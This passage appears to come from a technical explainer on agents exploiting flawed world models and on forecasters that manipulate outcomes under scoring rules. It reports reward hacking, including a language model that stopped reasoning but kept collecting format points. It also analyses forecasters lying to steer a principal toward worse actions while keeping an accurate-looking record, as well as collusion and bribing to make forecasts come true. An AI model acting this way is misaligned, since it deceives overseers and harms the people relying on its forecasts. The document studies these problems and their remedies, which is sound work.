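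That helps only if R(s, a) is correct. In MONA, R(s, a) includes the overseer's forecast, so an error in the forecast is an error in the reward function. Skalse and colleagues' theorem then applies instead. The shop's flattering chatbot has a reward that reverses a ranking in this way, although the chatbot uses no world model.

Myopic training thus moves the error into the forecaster without removing it, because an overseer who calculates approval with a faulty world model passes the model's errors on to the agent. If the overseer uses a model with an error of 0.01 to add up rewards over an effective horizon of 11 steps, the total can be wrong by up to 1, the same limit as for an agent that plans for itself.

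An agent that plans one step ahead has fewer opportunities to find the predictor's errors than an agent that plans 20 steps ahead. With ten actions available at each step, the one-step agent chooses among ten actions, while the 20-step agent chooses among 10²⁰ sequences.

### The fireballs that disappeared

The best-known early case of exploitation is in *World Models*. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario based on the video game *Doom*, where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. They trained a world model on the recordings, then trained an agent entirely inside the model. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

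In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations unlike the model's training data, where its predictions are wrong. They had also given the agent access to the model's internal memory, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory.

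To fix this, the researchers made the model's predictions more random, using a setting called temperature. An exploit that depends on a precise sequence of movements is less reliable when the predictions are noisy. The scores are averages, and those for the real game are over 100 rounds.

| Temperature during training | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
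| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play, no training | – | 210 |

A designer who saw only the scores in the model would choose the agent trained at 0.10, which did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The best agent in the real game ranked fourth of five in the model.

At a temperature of 0.10, the main problem was that the model's monsters hardly ever fired, whatever the agent did, and not that the agent exploited the model cleverly. Almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum, so the agent had nothing to learn from training, and the model was nearly trivial in the theorem's sense.

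The remedy works only if some level of noise prevents the exploits while still letting the agent learn useful behaviour. At a noise setting of 1.30, the game in the model was already so hard that the agent learned less. Finding the right level also required testing in the real game, which was easy here but would not be for a robot or a medical adviser.

### The box that jumped into the hand

Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it. They trained the policy inside a video model with 1.4 billion parameters, which had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot moving about and handling things.

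In one simulated run, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an invisible force. Unlike the bucket trick in Tomato Watering, these tricks work only inside the model, so they earn no reward on a real robot.

Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, added the recordings to the training data and updated the model. They did this seven times, collecting 4.4 more hours of data. After the updates, the box stayed where it was when the policy tried the same exploits in the model. People also explored the model with a virtual reality headset and collected extra data wherever the model behaved oddly.

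The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations, without using a world model, succeeded in 7. A policy trained with PPO, another learning algorithm, in the same repaired model succeeded in only 1, so repairing a model does not guarantee a good policy. The published comparison does not include a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the repairs.

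This kind of retraining requires that a policy can safely act on false predictions. A robot that fails to lift a box does little harm, but *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. Nobody could deliberately collect data like that. For the shop's chatbot, the method would mean giving real buyers bad advice to see how it turned out, which simulated outcomes are supposed to avoid.

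It also assumes that repeated repairs to the model will eventually stop policies from exploiting it. Each round produces a new policy optimised against the latest model, and that policy may find a different flaw. Seven rounds were enough in the experiment, which involved only one robot and one box.

### Shorter simulated runs

A video model generates new frames from frames it has already generated, so early errors feed into later ones. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by starting some simulated runs from recorded moments close to the critical part of a task, such as a point where the policy tends to fail. The model then has fewer steps in which to go wrong. *WoVR* also updates the video model once, halfway through training, with data from the improved policy.

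The robot policies tested here take camera images and a written instruction as input and produce movements. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks used in place of the real world, and the other two columns show results on real robot arms. WMPO is an earlier method that trains policies in a world model without specific protection against the model's errors.

| Success rate | LIBERO | Franka arm | Piper arm |
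|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.5% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Training outside the model, with the same number of attempts | 44.6% | – | – |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

WMPO improved the policies without special protection, so training in a flawed model can still help. But on the longest LIBERO tasks, success stayed at 13.8% with WMPO, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. This fits the theoretical concern about long horizons. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protective measures, because WMPO also used a different and less accurate video model.

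*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks with several stages. It starts short simulated runs from recorded states at the beginning of each stage and rewards the policy for completing that stage. A real robot's success rate on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. The average improvement over six real tasks was 16.7%.

*World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, describes short runs as a common defence. To use them, designers must be able to divide a task into stages and have recordings from the start of each. Short runs also shift some of the forecasting into the reward, much as MONA does. If the way the robot completes one stage affects the next, a reward for the first stage alone won't reflect that effect unless the designers have anticipated it.

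### Reducing the reward for suspicious film

Another remedy keeps the flawed runs but pays less for them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a detector to give each short piece of generated film a hallucination score H, from 0 for a faithful prediction to 1 for a very unreliable one. The policy then receives

(1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. To create training data for the detector, they generated film from recorded actions and compared it with what the camera had really seen, measuring differences in content, depth and motion as well as image quality. Once trained, the detector no longer needs the real film.

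The invented scores below show what the penalty does.

| Simulated run | Original reward | H | Reward with α = 0.3 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine success | 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Hallucinated success | 1 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Genuine failure | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, genuine success gets the highest reward, but a hallucinated success still gets more than a genuine failure. The training algorithm compares runs within a group, so it reinforces the hallucination if no run in the group truly succeeds.

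Reinforcement learning in the world model with the detector raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. Without the detector, the same training reached 60.9%, so the detector added 2.8 percentage points. It raised success by 8 points on one group of tasks and lowered it by 2.4 on another, where a stronger penalty turned the loss into a gain. On a real humanoid robot, success over two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80.0%, or from 27 to 32 successes in 40 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

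Chen and colleagues also checked the detector against human judgement on 50 clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. It achieved an AUROC of 0.94. Using poor image quality alone to predict hallucination scored 0.31, worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to have better image quality. A judge who trusted the sharper-looking clips would therefore tend to trust the hallucinated ones.

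The 50 pieces of film came from a fixed set, and no policy had searched for film that would fool the detector. In training, the policy gets more reward if it finds a hallucination that the detector scores low, so the detector can be gamed as other forecasters can. The remedy assumes that such hallucinations are rare or hard to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-designed measures may not capture every kind of hallucination.

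### Asking people which prediction is realistic

People who can't show a robot how to do a task can often tell when a video of the task breaks the laws of physics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using these judgements to correct the world model itself. A person picks the more realistic of two predicted events, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that event relative to the other.

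People comparing simulated outcomes have to be asked which is more realistic, not which is more successful. In the paper's example, one simulated route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked which route is better might choose the shorter one and reinforce the error, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

If the model gives probabilities p₀ and p₁ to two possible results of the same action, the method takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be p₀ / (p₀ + p₁). For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.4 to being stopped by it, the method predicts that people will choose being stopped 40% of the time. Each label that favours being stopped raises this figure and makes the model less likely to predict passing through the wall.

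RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects comparisons mostly in situations where their predictions disagree, because most comparisons would otherwise go to predictions the model already gets right. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number of labels was spread evenly over the maze.

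These labels came from a program that knew the right answers, whereas people's labels would contain mistakes. The method is also far more practical for repairing a model than for building one. Learning from scratch took about a million labels to reach an error similar to that from a thousand recorded moves.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but didn't test whether an agent could exploit them. At 97.2% accuracy, a model still mispredicts about one move in 36, and a planner may need only one wall that the model wrongly predicts it can pass through. The method also assumes that people can see the error. They can judge whether a box has jumped, but have no such intuition about whether a buyer will still like a television in a year.

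### Avoiding what the model doesn't know

A more cautious approach leaves the model's errors in place and discourages the agent from entering situations where they are likely. Designers often train several models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe three methods from 2020 and 2021 that take this cautious, or pessimistic, approach. MOPO lowers the predicted reward where the models disagree, and MOReL stops a simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty directly.

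In this invented example, three models predict the reward for two plans, and the designers subtract half the gap between the highest and lowest predictions.

| Plan | Three predictions | Average | Average after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

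The penalty stops the agent from exploiting errors that only some of the models make, but not errors they all share. Shared errors are likely when the models have all learned from the same incomplete data.

The humanoid experiment shows that a model's apparent confidence can be misleading. Amigo and colleagues also trained a smaller model of the same robot and sampled eight predictions for each of 64 recorded runs. The ratio of the predictions' variation to their error was 0.275 for the smaller model and 0.665 for the large one. They describe the smaller model as "confidently wrong", and policies trained in it failed in all ten attempts with the box. The test measured variation within one model, not disagreement in an ensemble, but a pessimistic method that relied on either would fail in the same way if that signal stayed low where the errors were large.

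Even when pessimism works, it keeps the agent in situations that the data cover well, so the agent gives up some of the new behaviour that world models are supposed to make possible.

### Whether the worst case predicts the failures

Most models will do better than the safe-horizon formula guarantees. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the formula's limit with the actual reversals in a three-state environment with an effective horizon of 10, for policies that differ in a single probability.

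| Relation between the two models | Error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking of policies | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| One model is trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The pair with the largest error had a much smaller reversal than the pair above it. The errors matter only if they change the order of policies that the agent might choose, and δ doesn't measure whether they do.

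The formula gives almost no guidance for the learned game and the humanoid. It uses the model's worst error in any situation, so a single impossible event that the model predicts with certainty, such as a box jumping into a hand, raises δ to 1. The limit then allows a reversal of up to h − 1, nearly all the available reward, even if the model is accurate everywhere else. The theory also assumes a finite number of states, and none of the robot experiments measured δ.

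The harm from model errors varied widely. The *Doom* agent trained at the lowest temperature survived 1,893 fewer steps in the real game than in the model, out of a possible 2,100. WMPO's policies, trained in a model that also made mistakes, got better at their real tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal account of how a model's hallucinations affect the policy that learns from it. Until somebody provides one, designers can use the theory as a reason to choose shorter horizons and more accurate models, but they have to test policies outside the model to find out how much harm its errors have done.

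## Can the forecaster gain by shaping the outcome?

The world models in these experiments learned from recordings, so their predictions could not change the events used to measure their accuracy. But if a forecaster guides real decisions and developers reward it for accuracy, it may be able to raise its reward by making events easier to predict.

### Scores that reward honesty

Proper scoring rules give honest forecasts the best expected score, and strictly proper ones give every other forecast a lower expected score. The log score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and reports p, expects

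q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61 for reporting it honestly, compared with −0.69 for reporting 0.5 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9. Another strictly proper rule uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better.

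These rules work well when the forecast can't affect the event. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news, using the log score as the reward. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cut-off date. The events were all decided before training began, so no forecast could influence them. A second, frozen model looked up what had happened without seeing the forecasts.

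On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the untrained model did barely better. The trained model beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times its size and scored 0.211. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Turtel and colleagues did not test a forecaster that keeps learning after people start acting on its forecasts.

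An outcome the forecaster can't influence protects only the part of the reward that depends on it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of two research ideas had done better on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It could earn another point for using the right format, which included a marked section for its reasoning. Partway through training, it stopped reasoning but kept collecting the format points. When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer.

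The predictions were still good, with 72.7% correct compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The hack damaged only the explanations, but an overseer might rely on those when deciding whether to trust a forecast. Training the model first on a small set of written explanations prevented the hack with one learning algorithm. With another, the explanations still shrank to superficial claims, such as one idea being more recent, even when neither description contained a date.

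### Forecasts that change the event

As an example of performative prediction, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, a forecast of p leads to an actual probability of

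p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate only at 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives the expected log score for each of these forecasts and for the forecast with the highest expected score.

| Forecast of a bank run | Resulting probability | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

A forecaster that maximises its score would therefore announce a 97% chance of a run. The announcement makes a run very likely, though the forecast is still inaccurate. An honest forecast of 10% was possible and would have been much better for the bank.

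The incentive arises because common scoring rules give higher scores for predictable events. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected log score of −0.69, while one of 99% has an expected score of −0.06. If the forecaster can influence the event, it gains by pushing the probability towards 0 or 1. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that, in the worst case, this could put lives at risk, because dead people are more predictable than living ones.

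Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate. They simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities that resulted from making it, where 0 means an accurate forecast.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. When there are two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small. But these rules are impractical because they penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that avoid the incentive to manipulate, but only under a particular model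 of how forecasts affect a yes-or-no event.

### How a forecaster might come to do this

Ordinary training on past data doesn't reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome, because it improves each forecast while treating the outcome as fixed, even if an earlier forecast helped cause it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this training leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% would settle at 10%, and one that starts above 60% would settle at 90%. The forecaster could therefore cause a run without aiming for one.

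Hudson describes four ways in which a forecaster might nevertheless start to exploit its influence:

- The forecaster might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, either because its designers built it to search or because it learned to.
- Developers might train many versions and keep the ones with the best scores, or competition between companies might have the same effect. Either would favour a version whose forecasts happen to make events predictable.
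- A model trained only on past events might learn to pursue a high score in general, and continue to do so once its forecasts affect events.
- Developers might create powerful models with a method other than gradient descent, the usual technique of making many small adjustments that reduce error.

In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a longer account of the same work, Hudson considers deliberate search the most likely and most dangerous of these. The argument is about what could happen, and neither account includes an example from a real forecasting system.

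### A forecast for each action

In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be right for them, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just too low to get the patient extra care. One remedy is to ask for a forecast under each possible response, here the risk with extra care and the risk without it.

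The correct forecasts are 20% with extra care and 90% without it, whatever the hospital decides. But the hospital can observe only the result of the treatment it chooses. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the extra care, and the forecast of 20% has an expected log score of −0.50. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The forecast of 90% then has a better expected score, −0.33, and nobody finds out that the forecast for extra care was false.

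Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied this problem in general. In their example, a principal (whoever asks for the forecasts and acts on them) chooses between two actions. The better one succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. The principal always takes the action with the higher forecast, so an honest forecaster's expected log score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

If the forecaster says that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the principal takes the worse one, and the expected score rises to

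0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster's record would look excellent because its forecasts for the actions taken would all be accurate. A principal who checked only that record would have no reason to suspect that it kept choosing the worse action.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designers don't have to specify which ones they want. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the same lie also helps the forecaster under the Brier score, reducing the expected error from 0.25 to 0.19. The paper proves more generally that if forecasts can influence the choice of action at all, ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee an honest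 forecast even for the action taken.

### Remedies with one forecaster

The principal can give every forecast a chance of being tested by sometimes taking an action that looks worse. In the method of Yiling Chen and colleagues (2011), the principal takes every action with some probability and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the principal takes the better-looking action nine times in ten. The forecast for that action is scored nine times as often as the other forecast, but each score counts one-ninth as much, so the two forecasts have equal weight on average. The expected score is then −1.26 for honesty and −1.48 for the lie.

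This requires the principal to take actions that look terrible, and to know the exact probability of taking each one. Lowering the probability of a dangerous action reduces the risk, but it also makes data on it scarce. If the principal takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, it takes about 10,000 decisions to get one training example, and that example's score is multiplied by 10,000.

Another solution, from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), is to reward the forecaster in proportion to the principal's utility. The forecaster then gains by steering the principal to the best action. This alone doesn't ensure an accurate forecast, since many forecasts can lead to the same choice. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy bonus, which must be small enough that the forecaster doesn't gain by steering the principal to a worse action.

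In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the bonus is 0.2 times (1 − the squared error). An honest forecaster earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, while one who lies earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The bonus works here because it is at most 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 difference in value between the two actions.

Utility is hard to measure. Hudson argues that designers who could write down everything they value would already have solved much of the problem of controlling AI. If the principal instead reports afterwards how good the result was, the forecaster has a reason to influence that report, for example with bribes or threats.

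Boeken and colleagues also propose penalising only the avoidable part of the error. For an event with probability p and a forecast of f, the expected squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the unavoidable uncertainty, which is smaller for predictable events. If the principal estimates and subtracts it, the forecaster no longer gains from predictability. In the example, honesty and the lie then both have an expected penalty of zero, so the subtraction removes the reward for lying without making honesty strictly better. The principal also needs at least two observed results for every action it takes in response to the same forecast, which is impossible for one-off decisions.

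### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters with the same information. With two, each forecaster's score is its own log score, or another strictly proper score, minus its rival's. The two scores add up to zero, so neither forecaster gains an advantage if the principal takes a more predictable action, because that action is easier for both to predict.

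The principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action. In the table, both forecasters correctly give the worse action a 0.25 chance of success, but they may lie about the better one.

| A's forecast for the better action | B's forecast for the better action | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Better | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Better | −0.22 | 0.22 |
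| 0.2 | 0.2 | Worse | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, B's honest forecast leads the principal to take the better action and exposes A's lie. A's log score is 0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.92, and B's is −0.69, so A loses by about 0.22. Even if the lie had worked, A would have gained nothing, because both forecasters would have scored the same on the worse action.

Hudson proved that this holds in general. In any equilibrium, meaning a set of forecasts that neither forecaster can improve on by changing only its own, the principal takes the best action and has correct forecasts for it. The proof starts by showing that an honest forecaster can't expect a negative score, because nobody can expect to beat a correct forecast. The two scores add up to zero, so each forecaster's expected score must be zero in equilibrium.

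Harmful lies would let a forecaster do better than zero by changing its report. Suppose both forecasters say the worse action has a 0.6 chance of success, and the principal takes it. If one corrects its forecast to 0.25, the principal still believes the other and takes the same action, so the honest forecaster expects to win by about 0.25. Or suppose both understate the better action, as in the last row of the table. Either one can then report 0.5, get the principal to take that action and expect to win by 0.22, so neither set of lies is an equilibrium.

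Hudson also proved that a symmetric scoring rule must have this zero-sum form to achieve this, so developers can't expect to get the right incentives by accident.

With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one also works for a principal who maximises expected utility. In the middle row, the average for the better action is 0.35, still above 0.25.

A forecaster could still influence anything that the list of actions leaves open. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast of a disappointing meal might lead them to order a cheaper dish. More detailed options reduce this influence but make the list much longer. Hudson shows that the principal can search the list by repeatedly comparing its two halves and discarding one, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

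### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the method in a simulated problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The principal chose actions at random, but was more likely to choose those with better forecasts. Training directly rewarded forecasters for improving their score by influencing this choice.

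A forecaster trained alone became the most accurate on the actions the principal took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving at about that point. With zero-sum training, accuracy and utility both kept rising. Hudson compared two versions of this training, one in which the forecaster competed with an identical copy and another in which random changes inside the network made the two forecasts slightly different. The two versions performed about equally well.

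A second experiment started with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Zero-sum training with slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster then has a reason to get an action tested. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters.

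The experiments show that the incentive can shape a neural network's behaviour and that zero-sum training can counter it. They don't directly test the theorem about a principal who always takes the best-looking action, because the principal in the experiments chose at random. The problem was also tiny, and manipulation appeared because Hudson deliberately trained for it, so the results don't indicate how often it would arise by accident.

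### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows much less than the other, the incentive to lie returns. Suppose B knows nothing and gives every action a 0.5 chance of success, and the principal averages the two forecasts. If A honestly reports 0.5 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse one, the averages are 0.5 and 0.375, so the principal takes the better action and A's expected score is 0. If A instead reports 0.2 for the better action, that action's average falls to 0.35, so the principal takes the worse action and A's expected score rises to 0.13.

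Hudson spent a long time looking for a rule that guarantees honest forecasts when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the principal's choice of action reveals something about the other forecasts. A forecaster may therefore do best by reporting what it would believe after learning that the principal chose the action, instead of what it believes initially.

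Two copies of the same model would have the same knowledge. But each copy has a reason to be honest only if it treats the other's forecast as fixed. If it assumes the other will always do the same as it does, it expects a score of zero whether it lies or not, so it has no incentive to do either.

Forecasters can't raise their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. In the paper's preprint, Hudson (2024) proved that groups of forecasters can even help the principal. When the principal averages many forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to get the principal to choose an action whose value the others understate, but several acting together can do so and profit from it.

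This protection depends on the forecasters having nothing else at stake. If both benefited from the worse action, they could agree to tell the lies in the last row of the table without lowering their scores. Boutilier (2012) proposes payments that offset an expert's interest in the decision. But the principal has to know what that interest is, which is difficult if an AI has developed goals that its designers didn't intend.

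Zero-sum scoring also fails if a forecaster can influence events other than through its forecast. In a discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a reader imagined a forecaster that bribes the likely winner of an election to drop out, then bets on another candidate. Hudson agreed that forecasters able to do such things would have a reason to make their own predictions come true. A system that can only output forecasts is safer in this respect than one that can also send emails or spend money.

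### When the forecast sets an agent's reward

Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts two replies to a buyer, and a forecaster predicts how likely each is to serve the buyer well. Training rewards each draft according to its forecast, but the buyer sees only the one with the higher forecast. If a careful reply would serve half of such buyers well and a pushy one a quarter, the forecaster has the same incentive to lie as in Othman and Sandholm's example. The lie that benefits it most would teach the chatbot to be pushy, even though the chatbot did nothing to deceive the forecaster.

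Hudson warns that this would train an agent to take actions that are easy to predict instead of ones the developers want. Basic zero-sum scoring isn't enough to prevent this, because training also uses forecasts for the reply the buyer never sees, and the scoring doesn't strictly reward honesty in those forecasts. Hudson's solution is to choose at random among the actions the principal would accept if it knew the true probabilities. Under some further conditions, honest forecasts for all of those actions are then strictly best, and the principal never has to take a terrible action just to test a forecast.

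Hudson's experiments trained forecasters but did not use their forecasts to train an agent, so the application to an agent's reward is an inference from the theorems. Hudson suggests an experiment that would keep the best-scoring forecasters from a population and use their forecasts to produce training data for another model, which is expected to learn to maximise predictability.

The risk should also depend on how the forecaster learns. A MONA overseer that isn't rewarded for accuracy has no incentive to favor predictable actions, and neither does a frozen world model trained only on past data. Traders in a prediction market do have that incentive if their trades affect which action the agent takes. Developers could create the same pressure on a learned approval model by repeatedly replacing it with whichever version best predicted the agent's latest results.

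Honest forecasters can still reward the wrong behaviour. Two copies of a model share most of their mistakes, so if both overrate a pushy reply, neither can profit by correcting the other. Rewarding an agent on an honest forecast of the buyer's rating at the end of the chat would also encourage flattery.
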